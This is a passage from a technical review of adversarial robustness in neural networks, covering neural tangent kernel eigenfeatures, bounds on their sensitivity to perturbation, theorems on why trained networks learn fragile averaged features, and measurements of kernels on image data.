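where ζ is the average slope of the activation function for a standard Gaussian input (1/2 for ReLU), and the second term, built from the all-ones vector 1, stands for a constant offset. This approximation has a largest eigenvalue of order n/d, while the error is only of order n/d¹⁺ᵅ. Hu and colleagues then track how far the weights and the kernel move during training to show that the match lasts.

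The matrix XXᵀ/n has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance of the inputs. A direction in which the inputs have variance s therefore has an NTK eigenvalue of about ζ²ns/d, and the network first learns the directions in which the raw inputs vary most. By the end of the period the theorem covers, the linear model has closed all but a fraction d^(−cζ²s) of the gap to its final weight along a direction with variance s. Weights along directions with very small variance may still be far from their final values. If no variance is too close to zero, the network comes close to the best linear model before it starts to depart from it.

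Training the second layer as well adds a feature that depends on the length of the input vector. Hu and colleagues showed that this feature matters when the labels depend on that length.

In one of their experiments, a network with 256 hidden units was trained on 20,000 synthetic 50-dimensional examples. Its loss was indistinguishable from the linear model's for the first 1,000 steps, after which only the network kept improving. They found similar agreement for fully connected and convolutional networks with four hidden layers, trained to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 images reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. The theorem does not cover these images, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and a few directions carry much of the variance.

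The early features are directions in the raw input, so Goh's comparison of Δ with √λ applies directly to the linear model's robustness. But Hu and colleagues bound only the average difference between the network and the linear model over the data distribution, and they point out that the two may differ greatly where data are rare. Adversarial inputs may lie there, so the theorem doesn't prove that the network in early training is as robust as the linear model it tracks.

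### The 1/λ bound on eigenfeatures

Singh and colleagues address robustness in their Proposition 5.2, which says that a perturbation within radius Δ changes an eigenfeature by at most the order of 1/λᵢ. They assume that the gradient of the kernel with respect to x changes by at most L times the distance x moves. A first-order expansion then gives

fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ (δᵀ∇Θ(x, X) + R) vᵢ vᵢᵀY

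where the assumption limits the remainder R. (They print the limit as L‖δ‖/2. The usual one is L‖δ‖²/2, which is smaller when ‖δ‖ is below 1, so the slip is harmless for small perturbations.) They then treat everything after λᵢ⁻¹ as constant, which leaves 1/λᵢ.

However, the rest of the expression also depends on the eigenvalue. Since Θ(X, X)vᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, the λᵢ⁻¹ in front cancels at the training inputs. The eigenfeature's values there are vᵢvᵢᵀY, which does not depend on λᵢ. The effect of a perturbation depends on the gradient of Θ(x, X)vᵢ, which can also shrink with λᵢ. For a linear kernel, the gradient shrinks in proportion to √λᵢ, so the change in the eigenfeature grows as 1/√λᵢ. If two of the kernel's eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100 and the labels have equal components along both eigenvectors, the bound differs by a factor of 100, but the actual sensitivity differs by a factor of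 10.

The proposition also gives only an upper bound, so it can show that an eigenfeature with a large eigenvalue is stable, but not that one with a small eigenvalue is fragile.

Finally, the smoothness assumption excludes ReLU networks. The similarity Θ(x, xⱼ) peaks sharply as x passes a training input xⱼ. Its gradient jumps there, so no finite L works for all inputs.

### A tighter bound from the kernel norm

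A tighter bound follows from a standard inequality for kernels. This argument is not in Singh and colleagues' paper. A kernel assigns each input x a point Φ(x) in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, so that Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). A function built from the kernel is linear in this space, and its kernel norm ‖f‖ is the length of its weight vector. As Bietti and Mairal state, any such function satisfies

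|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖

The squared norm of an eigenfeature is λᵢ⁻²(vᵢᵀY)²·vᵢᵀΘ(X, X)vᵢ, which simplifies to (vᵢᵀY)²/λᵢ. Therefore

|fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ (|vᵢᵀY|/√λᵢ) · D

where D = ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ is the distance that the perturbation moves the input in kernel space. The factor in front of D is just the size of the signal alignment, |aᵢ|. The bound needs no assumption about smoothness, and it has 1/√λᵢ in place of 1/λᵢ.

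The kernel determines how D depends on the size of the perturbation. For smooth kernels, D is proportional to it when the perturbation is small. For the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network, Bietti and Mairal proved that no such proportional limit exists, and that

D ≤ √(m‖δ‖) + 2‖δ‖

where m is the smaller of the two input lengths. Their formula for the kernel also shows that the square root is the true rate and not just a loose limit. For two inputs of length 1 separated by a small angle θ, D is approximately √(2θ/π). An angle of 0.01 radians gives D ≈ 0.08, and a perturbation a quarter as large still gives half that distance.

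The square root comes from hidden units switching on or off. When the input turns by an angle θ, a fraction θ/π of the randomly initialised units switch, and each switch changes the gradient with respect to that unit's weights by an amount that doesn't shrink with θ. The squared distance is therefore proportional to θ. If only the output layer trains, these gradients don't contribute to D, which is then at most the size of the perturbation.

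The square-root scaling is the worst case over functions with a given norm, and a single eigenfeature can be less sensitive to small perturbations. An eigenfeature is a weighted sum of n similarities Θ(x, xⱼ). On the sphere, each similarity has at most a kink at xⱼ, so a small enough perturbation changes the sum in proportion to the perturbation's size.

The exact answer is available for inputs on the circle. In the table, the labels are a single wave, cos(kθ), and the perturbation rotates the input by 0.01 radians. The eigenvalues are those of Basri and colleagues for the network with biases. The changes and bounds are calculated from those eigenvalues and are not results from the paper.

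| Frequency k | 1/λ, relative to k = 1 | Largest actual change | Kernel-norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.020 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.030 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 217 | 0.100 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 887 | 0.200 | 3.55 |

The second column also gives the relative time needed to learn each wave. From k = 10 to k = 20, the actual change and the kernel-norm bound both double, while 1/λ roughly quadruples. So for large k, the kernel-norm bound depends on frequency in the right way here. But it is too large by a factor of 12 to 18, because of the square root. At k = 20 it exceeds 2, the largest change possible for a wave between −1 and 1, so it gives no information.

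Bietti and Mairal note that the functions a finite ReLU network computes, and even their linear approximations around the starting weights, lie outside the function space of the infinite-width kernel. These functions may be less smooth than the ones in that space. Bietti and Mairal suggest this as a possible source of adversarial vulnerability, and neither bound on eigenfeatures covers it.

### Spread compared with perturbation

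An eigenfeature that ranges over large values can change by a lot without its sign flipping, so the change has to be compared with the feature's typical size. On the training data, the root-mean-square value of fᵢ is |vᵢᵀY|/√n. Dividing the kernel-norm bound by this value cancels the labels:

relative change ≤ D / √(λᵢ/n)

The denominator is the spread of the data along the feature, since the variance is λᵢ/n. An eigenfeature is stable when this spread is large compared with how far a perturbation can move an input. For a linear kernel, the ratio of that distance to the spread is Goh's penalty Δ/√λ. Learning order and stability go together in the kernel regime because features with larger eigenvalues are learned earlier and are more stable.

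As in the linear model, a stable feature can be nearly useless. For wide networks, this happens when vᵢᵀY is small. The formula uses the spread in the training sample, which can differ from the spread in new data.

### The simulation by Singh and colleagues

This difference affects the simulation that Singh and colleagues ran to check their proposition. They used a one-layer linear network, f(x) = wᵀx/d, with d = 100 input dimensions and n = 1,000 Gaussian examples. One direction had variance 1 + √(d/n), or about 1.32, and all the others had variance 1. They perturbed the inputs with Δ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, plotted each eigenfeature's change against its eigenvalue, and reported that eigenfeatures with large eigenvalues changed less.

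For this network, the worst ℓ2 perturbation changes an eigenfeature by exactly Δ·|vᵢᵀY|/(d√λᵢ). For any data, this change must fall as the eigenvalue λᵢ rises, unless the label components vᵢᵀY offset it. The plot is therefore a check on the algebra. It also cannot show that the rate is 1/λᵢ rather than 1/√λᵢ, because the exact rate for a linear network is 1/√λᵢ.

The choice of variance makes the simulation even less informative. The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, a result in random matrix theory, gives the condition under which a single high-variance direction becomes visible in a sample. If n and d are large and all other variances are 1, the raised variance must exceed 1 + √(d/n). At or below that value, the leading eigenvector of the sample covariance becomes, in the limit, perpendicular to the true high-variance direction. The simulation sets the variance exactly at this threshold.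 Some overlap remains because there are only 100 dimensions, but the top eigenfeature is a poor estimate of the true high-variance direction.

Most of the differences between eigenvalues in the simulation are therefore sampling noise. Even if every true variance were 1, the sample variances would range from about (1 − √0.1)² = 0.47 to (1 + √0.1)² = 1.73. Relative to its size on the training data, an eigenfeature changes by 1.46Δ at the bottom of this range and 0.76Δ at the top, so the top features look about twice as robust. On new data, the true variance in every direction is between 1 and 1.32, so the relative change is between 0.87Δ and Δ, and most of the top features' apparent advantage disappears.

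A larger variance would make a better test. With a variance of 5 in the special direction, the same theory predicts a squared cosine of 0.97 between the leading sample eigenvector and the true direction. On new data, the top eigenfeature would change by about 0.45Δ relative to its size, compared with about Δ for the others.

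## Theorems in which gradient descent learns the signal but not robustly

The proofs for linear models and very wide networks assume fixed features, but several theorems cover two-layer networks that learn their features. In each theorem, training produces a network that classifies almost every clean input correctly but fails under small adversarial perturbations, even though a more robust network exists. The direction an attacker exploits usually has at least as much variance as the useful features, so low variance can't explain these failures in general.

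### Clustered data and ReLU networks

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) draw inputs from k Gaussian clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster centre has length √d, the centres are nearly perpendicular, and each cluster has one of two labels. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on the logistic or exponential loss, using gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

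The clusters lie a distance of order √d apart, so no classifier can withstand ℓ2 perturbations much longer than that. Frei and colleagues construct a ReLU network that withstands perturbations of length √d/8. It has one neuron per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron inactive on inputs from the other clusters. Trained networks are much less robust when the number of clusters, k, is large. If each label covers at least a fixed fraction of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the predicted label of nearly every test input. The same perturbation, up to sign, works on all these inputs and on every network that training could converge to, which fits the observation that attacks transfer between networks.

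The proof uses an earlier result about where training ends up, rather than following the training process. Once the loss on n examples falls below 1/n, the direction of the weights converges to a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for fitting every example by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. In such a solution, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training inputs, and Frei and colleagues show that every cluster contributes a similar amount. Near any input, the trained network's output therefore responds to pushes along all k centres, while the constructed network responds to only one. Equal pushes along k perpendicular centres change the output k times as much as a single push, but the combined perturbation is only √k times as long.

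The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as training reaches the required loss, but its condition on the number of clusters is strict. With perpendicular centres and a noise standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the condition excludes even two clusters in a million dimensions. With a standard deviation of 1/√d, it allows 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) had earlier proved a similar result for nearly perpendicular training points, but only for perturbations of the training inputs and only when there are fewer training examples than input dimensions.

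### A case with eight clusters

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a paper. Eight cluster centres of length 10 lie along the first eight coordinate axes, so centre 1 is (10, 0, 0, …) and centre 2 is (0, 10, 0, …). Clusters 1 to 4 are positive, clusters 5 to 8 are negative, and there is no noise. One way to classify them is to use a single neuron per class, pointing at the average of that class's centres:

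f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) − ReLU(x₅ + x₆ + x₇ + x₈)

The output is 10 at centre 1. An attacker who subtracts t from each of the first four coordinates and adds t to each of the other four lowers the output to 10 − 8t. The output reaches zero at t = 1.25, a perturbation of length 1.25 × √8 = 3.54. No linear classifier can do better than 3.54 on these centres, so the averaging network gains no robustness from its nonlinearity.

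The alternative is to give each cluster its own neuron and square the outputs:

g(x) = ReLU(x₁)² + … + ReLU(x₄)² − ReLU(x₅)² − … − ReLU(x₈)²

At centre 1 this output is 100, and the attack above only lowers it to 70. The three small negative values in coordinates 2 to 4 have no effect, and the four values of 1.25 in the negative class contribute little once squared. The shortest successful attack lowers x₁ to 5 and raises one negative-class coordinate to 5, a perturbation of length 7.07. That is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier can be robust to longer perturbations at every centre. With 50 such clusters, the averaging network would fail under a perturbation of length 1.41, while the network with separate neurons would still withstand any shorter than 7.07.

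### Why the neurons average

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that gradient descent finds the averaging solution. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, with perpendicular centres of length √d and noise with standard deviation 1. The network's output weights are fixed, and its other weights start very small. After a finite number of steps, every positive neuron's weights are close to the same multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and the same holds for the negative neurons and centres. Clean accuracy is then nearly perfect, but accuracy under ℓ2 attack at a radius of order √(d/k) is nearly zero. The proof requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters if we ignore constants, but they also saw the averaging in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

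The cause lies in how neurons turn early in training. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study this phase for a family of activation functions in which a neuron with weights w outputs

ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

Setting p = 1 gives an ordinary ReLU. While the weights are tiny, each neuron changes mostly in direction. Each centre that activates a neuron and belongs to the neuron's class pulls on it in proportion to cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between them.

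Suppose a neuron points along (0.8, 0.6), between two centres of its class at (1, 0) and (0, 1). With p = 1, both centres pull equally, and the neuron turns towards their average. With p = 2, the combined pull is along (0.8, 0.6), so the neuron does not turn. With p = 3, the combined pull is along (0.64, 0.36), which is closer to the first centre, so the neuron turns towards that centre. A higher power makes neurons settle on separate centres.

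Min and Vidal studied data with K perpendicular centres of length 1 and little noise. They showed that the averaging classifier fails against ℓ2 perturbations just larger than 1/√K, whereas the classifier with separate centres and p of at least 2 withstands perturbations of almost √2/2, or about 0.71. They proved this for classifiers written down by hand, and only conjectured that training leads to them. Li and colleagues then proved the conjecture for ReLU, in a slightly different setting. Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that, with the polynomial activation, gradient flow finds an optimally robust classifier without adversarial examples.

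Experiments on real data partly support the new activation, but it is unclear whether it helps for the reason the theory gives. When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even from odd digits in MNIST, accuracy under ℓ∞ attack rose with p, but the neurons did not learn individual digits. The networks were also more robust on the ordinary ten-digit task, whose classes lack the subclass structure the theory assumes.

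Finer labels can also prevent averaging. Li and colleagues proved that a network trained to predict an input's cluster, and then used for the two-class task, withstands ℓ2 perturbations of order √d. The labels alone don't guarantee this, because a fragile network can also identify every cluster correctly. Gradient descent finds the robust one. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, they divided the ten classes into two groups of five. A ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels was more robust on the two-group task than one trained on the two group labels. The result fits the theory, but ten labels carry more information than two, which may help robustness in other ways.

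### Sparse data and dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, use data in which each input combines a few of many possible features:

x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are d perpendicular features of length 1. The vector z has about k non-zero entries, each between 1/√k and 1 in size, and ξ is noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights w* all of similar size. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with biases.

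Near the start of training, small differences in the random starting weights determine which feature each neuron follows, and many neurons grow towards a single feature. Once the loss begins to fall, each neuron also picks up a little of every other feature. Up to constants, a neuron that has learned feature j ends up with weights

w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) Σ w*ᵢMᵢ, summed over all i other than j

Allen-Zhu and Li call the weighted sum of all features a dense mixture. This sum always agrees with the label on average, so each gradient step adds some of it to the neurons, even if they start out exactly equal to the pure features.

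With d = 10,000 and k = 28, each unwanted feature has a coefficient of about 0.003. A clean input of length 1 contains only about 28 features, often with opposing effects, so the mixture of unwanted features changes the neuron's response by only about 0.003. A perturbation of length 1 spread over all 10,000 features changes it by about 0.28, a hundred times as much. Training on clean inputs does little to remove the mixture because the mixture barely changes the neuron's response to them.

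For k = d^0.36, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the clean-trained network has nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost zero accuracy at every ℓ2 radius from k^−(0.5+10c) upwards, where c is a small constant. Adversarial training that starts from this network changes the weights only slightly and gives nearly perfect accuracy at radii up to k^−(0.5+c). This radius is larger than the first by a factor of k^(9c), which is only about 1.03 for k = 28 if c = 0.001. Their ℓ∞ theorem gives a clearer separation. The clean-trained network is fragile at a radius of about k⁻², while the adversarially trained network is robust at about k^−1.75, which is about three times as large for k = 100.

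In the proof, the biases grow on a schedule set by hand. Allen-Zhu and Li also report that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 left most neurons' weights close to their clean-trained values in AlexNet and ResNet-34, two standard image networks. The adversarial training started from those values, which weakens this evidence.

They also prove that when k is a very small power of d, no function built from their network's NTK does better than random guessing under attack, even at an ℓ∞ radius of k⁻¹⁰⁰. This holds however the weights are chosen, and even when the clean data are noise-free and linearly separable. Keeping only the most robust NTK eigenfeatures therefore could not produce a robust classifier on these data.

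### Strong features in few patches, weak features in many

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) divides each input into patches. Each class has a robust feature that appears strongly in a few patches and a non-robust feature that appears weakly in many. In a picture of a cat, the robust feature might be an ear and the non-robust feature a faint texture across the picture. A two-layer convolutional network applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the responses. The attacker can change each coordinate of the input by at most about the strength of the non-robust feature (an ℓ∞ limit).

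The network's activation is a smoothed ReLU that is cubic for small inputs. While responses are small, a filter therefore grows along a feature at a rate proportional to the sum of the feature's cubed strengths over all patches. Suppose one patch contains the robust feature at strength 10, and 5,000 patches contain the non-robust feature at strength 1. The sums are 1,000 and 5,000, so a filter that starts with equal components along both grows five times as fast along the non-robust feature. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 1 can replace the non-robust feature with another class's feature in every patch, but can only lower the robust feature's strength from 10 to 9.

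Li and Li prove that standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, and that adversarial training suppresses those features and strengthens the robust ones. The result for standard training depends heavily on their assumption that when feature strengths are raised to a power of at least 3 and summed, the weak features have a larger sum than the strong ones. If the example had 500 weak patches instead of 5,000, the sum would be 1,000 for the robust feature and 500 for the non-robust one, so the robust feature would grow faster.

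### Whether the fragile directions have low variance

In these data models, the fragile direction can have high, ordinary or zero variance. The variance entries follow from the data models, but the papers do not state them.

| Data | Fragile direction | Its variance | When the network acquires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular clusters | Positive centres minus negative centres | As high as any | From the start of learning |
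| Sparse features | Weighted sum of all features | Similar to each single feature | After the single features |
| Patches | Weak pattern in many patches | Higher than the robust pattern | Ahead of the robust pattern |
| Data confined to a subspace | Any direction outside the subspace | Zero | Present in the random starting weights |

The linear analysis gives the correct fragile radius for clustered data. In the eight-cluster example, each input's position along the fragile direction is +3.54 or −3.54, depending on its label. This position correlates perfectly with the label and has a variance of 12.5, and no direction has a higher variance. By Goh's formula, such a feature stays robustly useful up to a radius of √12.5 ≈ 3.54, which is exactly the radius at which the averaging network fails.

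The linear analysis misses the better nonlinear solution. By the same formula, the direction of a single cluster centre is robustly useful only up to a radius of 1.25, because it carries no information about the other seven clusters. Yet the more robust network consists of exactly these directions. It is more robust because squaring suppresses the small responses that an attacker could otherwise add together. A network can therefore learn a strong, well-aligned direction first and still be much less robust than the data allow.

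The sparse data show the same limitation. A feature that is usually absent but occasionally strong can have the same variance as one that is always present but weak. All directions in these data have a variance of order 1/d, so a linear classifier fails under perturbations of size about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. A network that ignores small responses can withstand perturbations of nearly order 1/√k, or 0.19 for k = 28.

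In the patch model, which pattern counts as robust depends on the norm. If the patches stay in fixed positions, the weak pattern in the example has 50 times the variance of the robust one. An ℓ2 attacker would need a perturbation of length 71 to erase the weak pattern, but only 10 to erase the robust one, so the labels "robust" and "non-robust" would swap under an ℓ2 limit on the whole perturbation. Li and Li write that their results extend to ℓ2, but in this example that would require a separate limit on each patch. The result is consistent with a linear analysis that uses the ℓ∞ norm, but it contradicts any rule that high-variance features are always robust.

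*Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) summarises a proof by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi that networks trained on data in a subspace are fragile to perturbations perpendicular to it, where the data have no variance. Each gradient step changes the first-layer weights by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on the weights' size improve robustness. Stopping training early cannot remove the fragility, because it comes from the starting weights and is not learned.

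In other models, the fragile components appear late. In the sparse model, the network learns single features before dense mixtures. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, prove that something similar can happen when a small network learns from a robust teacher network's predictions on perturbed inputs. If the teacher is confident about training examples whose robust features the student cannot represent, the student memorises noise in those examples, and the noise eventually outweighs the robust signal the student had learned. Stopping training early might help in both cases, but it would not recover the robust solution in the cluster model, where the neurons turn towards the class averages before the loss falls.

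## Measurements of tangent kernels on image data

The data models in the previous section show no consistent link between low variance and fragility, so we can't tell from theory alone which features of real images are fragile. Several groups have therefore computed tangent kernels on MNIST and CIFAR images. When the kernel is fixed, the eigenfeatures that gradient descent fits first tend to be the most robust. But an ordinary network's kernel changes a lot in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and one set of experiments traces part of the network's fragility to its early kernels.

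### Attacks on single eigenfeatures

Tsilivis and Kempe trained on 5,000 images for each of two tasks, recognising the ten MNIST digits and telling cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. They used the exact infinite-width kernels of seven architectures, five fully connected and two convolutional, and split each kernel's prediction into eigenfeatures. They plotted the usefulness and robustness of the 100 eigenfeatures with the largest eigenvalues. Usefulness is an eigenfeature's accuracy on held-out images when it is used alone for prediction. Robustness is its accuracy after a one-step FGSM attack aimed at that eigenfeature, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

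On both tasks and across architectures, the eigenfeatures at the top of the spectrum tended to keep some accuracy under attack, while many of the others failed despite predicting well on clean images. A fully trained kernel model adds up all its eigenfeatures, so it relies on both kinds, as Ilyas and colleagues had inferred indirectly.

The earlier bound on an eigenfeature's relative change predicts the direction of this trend, but not how many eigenfeatures remain robust at a given perturbation radius. Tsilivis and Kempe present their results mainly as scatter plots, so the strength of the trend is hard to quantify.

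The researchers plotted each eigenfeature's gradient with respect to an image's pixels to see what the eigenfeature responds to. For a picture of a car, the gradient of each of the five leading eigenfeatures looked much the same under all seven kernels. The fourth eigenfeature seemed to represent the picture's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. The gradients of useful but fragile eigenfeatures looked random.

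### How to read the scores

Under the eigenfeature formula, a feature can be perfectly robust yet carry no information about the label, which the paper does not discuss. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all pairs of images have positive similarity under these kernels. The top eigenvector of a matrix with only positive entries has entries of a single sign, so the top eigenfeature gives every image the same label. On a balanced two-class task, its accuracy is 50% both on clean images and under attack. Centring the pixel values can remove this feature.

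On MNIST, an eigenfeature's output is a single number multiplied by a fixed list of ten class scores. The predicted class is the one with the highest score if the number is positive and the lowest if it is negative. An eigenfeature can therefore predict only two of the ten digits, which limits its accuracy to about 20%. Tsilivis and Kempe call an MNIST eigenfeature useful if its accuracy exceeds 10%, so useful eigenfeatures have accuracies between 10% and about 20%.

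The choice of cars and aeroplanes may also favour the pattern. Dominant colour probably helps to separate the two classes because many aeroplanes appear against the sky. Such a cue varies a lot between images, predicts the label and is hard to change with a small perturbation. For two classes with similar colours and backgrounds, such as cats and dogs, the useful eigenfeatures could lie further down the spectrum.

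One-step FGSM can show that an eigenfeature is fragile, but an eigenfeature that withstands it might still fail under a stronger attack. The measurements therefore support the claim that many lower eigenfeatures are fragile more strongly than the claim that the top ones are robust.

The measurement is also a correlation across features that differ in more than their eigenvalues. In photographs, the patterns that vary most are usually broad and smooth, like overall brightness, while fine detail varies less. The scatter plots therefore can't separate the effect of the eigenvalue from that of smoothness. They also can't show what would happen in data where a fine pattern had large variance.

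### How closely kernels match wide networks

Results about kernel eigenfeatures apply to networks only if a network and its kernel fail in the same way. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this on two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units. They fixed the output weights at random values of +1 or −1, gave the first layer small random weights, and trained that layer on squared error for 100,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01. They trained three networks for each dataset from different random starting weights.

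At each stage of training, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image for both the network and the kernel's prediction at the matching time. FGSM takes its perturbation from the signs of this gradient, so similar gradients produce similar attacks. The cosine similarity between the two gradients stayed very high throughout training. Perturbations computed from the kernel reduced the network's accuracy about as much as those computed from the network itself, and both eventually lowered it to 0%.

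An attacker who knows the architecture and the training data could therefore compute a successful attack before anyone trains the network. The result may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks with different random starting weights had similar loss gradients, which clustered around the kernel's gradient, so an attack on one network was nearly the same as an attack on any other.

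The comparison depends on matching the network's training time to the kernel's. Tsilivis and Kempe did this by hand at epoch 1,000 and then assumed that the two times were proportional, as the theory predicts. They also subtracted each network's output at the random starting weights, because the kernel formula describes only what training adds.

This is good evidence that we can understand wide two-layer networks by analyzing their kernels. It does not cover the deeper and convolutional kernels in the eigenfeature plots, or networks that leave the kernel regime.

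### A study with no accurate but fragile eigenfeatures

Kim and Yang (2023), in *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network*, repeated the eigenfeature analysis for a type of training meant to make networks more robust. For each training example, the loss is

½ [ (f(x) − y)² + c‖∇ₓf(x)‖² ]

The second term penalises the output's sensitivity to the input, with a strength c varied between 0.001 and 1. They proved that a very wide network trained this way also follows a fixed kernel. This kernel compares input gradients as well as outputs, so its matrix has more rows than there are training examples and yields more eigenfeatures.

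With the penalty, Kim and Yang found that the accurate eigenfeatures were also robust, and that the inaccurate ones were not highly robust. Without the penalty, accuracy and robustness showed little or no correlation. Kim and Yang noted that this result also differs from Tsilivis and Kempe's plots, and attributed the difference to those plots coming from finite networks. That explanation cannot be right, because Tsilivis and Kempe computed their eigenfeatures from exact infinite-width kernels.

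The data and the attack are more likely causes. Kim and Yang used small tables of measurements, not images. The main one covers forest fires and has 224 examples with 11 inputs each. They also perturbed the inputs only once, with a gradient step against the full prediction of the unpenalised kernel, and tested every eigenfeature on the same perturbed inputs. Tsilivis and Kempe attacked each eigenfeature separately. A feature can survive an attack aimed at a different function and still fail under one aimed at itself, so Kim and Yang's results are weak evidence that the penalty removes fragile eigenfeatures.

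### Measuring a kernel that changes

For networks outside the kernel regime, researchers compute the empirical NTK at intervals and compare the matrices. The usual comparison is the kernel distance

S(K₁, K₂) = 1 − Tr(K₁K₂ᵀ) / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If we write each matrix as one long list of numbers, S is one minus the cosine of the angle between the lists. It is zero when one kernel is a positive multiple of the other, so it ignores overall growth.

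Kernel distance can be large even when the eigenvectors haven't moved, although papers often describe a large distance as a rotation of the kernel. Suppose a kernel has two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 4 and 1, and training raises the smaller eigenvalue to 4 without changing either eigenvector. The distance between the kernels before and after training is 0.14.

Another common measure is the share of the spectrum in the top 20 eigenvalues,

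(λ₁² + … + λ₂₀²) / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

Squaring the eigenvalues gives the largest ones most of the weight. If one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 249 are each 1, the top 20 account for 98% of the sum of squares but only 34% of the plain sum.

### The first few epochs

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly the kernel changes in practical networks. Their main experiments used ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They found similar results for a wider residual network and a simple convolutional one.

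Researchers trained a network normally up to a given epoch and froze its kernel to find out what it had learned by that point. They then trained a linear approximation of the network around its current weights, which amounts to kernel regression with the kernel learned so far. Within three to four epochs, the learned kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of 3. Linear training performed as well as full training if it began after 15% to 45% of the normal training time.

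The kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs, then kept changing at a steady rate. Fort and colleagues also copied a partly trained network and trained each copy on the data in a different random order. If they made the copies after the first two or three epochs, the copies ended up in the same region of low error, meaning that the error did not rise much along a straight line from one copy's weights to another's.

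For the claim about learning order, when the kernel changes matters more than how much it changes. A network fits its most easily learned features early, while its kernel is changing fastest, so the eigenfeatures of the kernel at the random starting weights may describe only a short part of training. Fort and colleagues did not test these networks with adversarial attacks, so their results do not show whether the kernel becomes more or less robust as it changes.

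### Alignment with the labels

Part of this early change turns the kernel towards the labels. The usual measure of this is the alignment

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

where y is the list of training labels. In terms of eigenvectors, the numerator is the sum of λᵢ(vᵢᵀy)², so A is large when the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. It reaches 1 only if the kernel has a single eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue and that eigenvector is proportional to the labels.

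Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, studied networks with very small starting weights and found that the kernel's alignment can be nearly complete before the loss noticeably falls. They call this silent alignment. Afterwards the kernel only grows in size, and the finished network makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with its final kernel. Such a network is a kernel model, but its kernel changed greatly during training because the network learned it from the data.

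They derived the effect for linear networks on whitened inputs. Take a two-layer network with starting weights of size σ and a target of strength s along a direction β. While the weights are still small, the kernel grows towards a multiple of

xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x′

which gives the direction β twice the eigenvalue of any other direction. This alignment takes a time of about 1/s, whereas the loss starts to fall after about (1/s)·ln(s/σ²), the same kind of delay that Saxe and colleagues found. With s = 1, the two times are 1 and 4.6 for σ = 0.1, and 1 and 9.2 for σ = 0.01. Smaller starting weights separate the two phases more clearly.

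Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. Alignment settled at around time 50, and the loss and the kernel's size began to change at around time 300. They saw the same pattern on 1,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, and in a wide residual network trained on 100 images.

Whitening is important for this result. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the kernel's eigenvectors must keep changing while the loss falls, and the finished network no longer matches kernel regression with its final kernel. The effect is therefore weaker on ordinary images. Alignment itself doesn't depend on whitening, however. Atanasov and colleagues cite several studies in which the kernel's eigenvectors turned towards the labels throughout training.

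Alignment complicates the link between variance and robustness. With a fixed kernel, the eigenvalues depend only on the inputs and the architecture, so it makes sense to ask whether high-variance features also predict the label. In a learned kernel, a feature can have a large eigenvalue because it predicts the label. On whitened data, where the inputs have equal variance in every direction, the labels alone determine which direction gets the largest eigenvalue. This process does not favour robust features over fragile ones that predict the label equally well.

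### Kernels under adversarial training

Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked the empirical NTK of convolutional networks, one with three layers for MNIST and one with six for all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained each network for 200 epochs, either normally or adversarially with 20-step PGD. The ℓ∞ radii were again 0.3 and 8/255. They computed the kernel on the same batch of a few hundred images each time.

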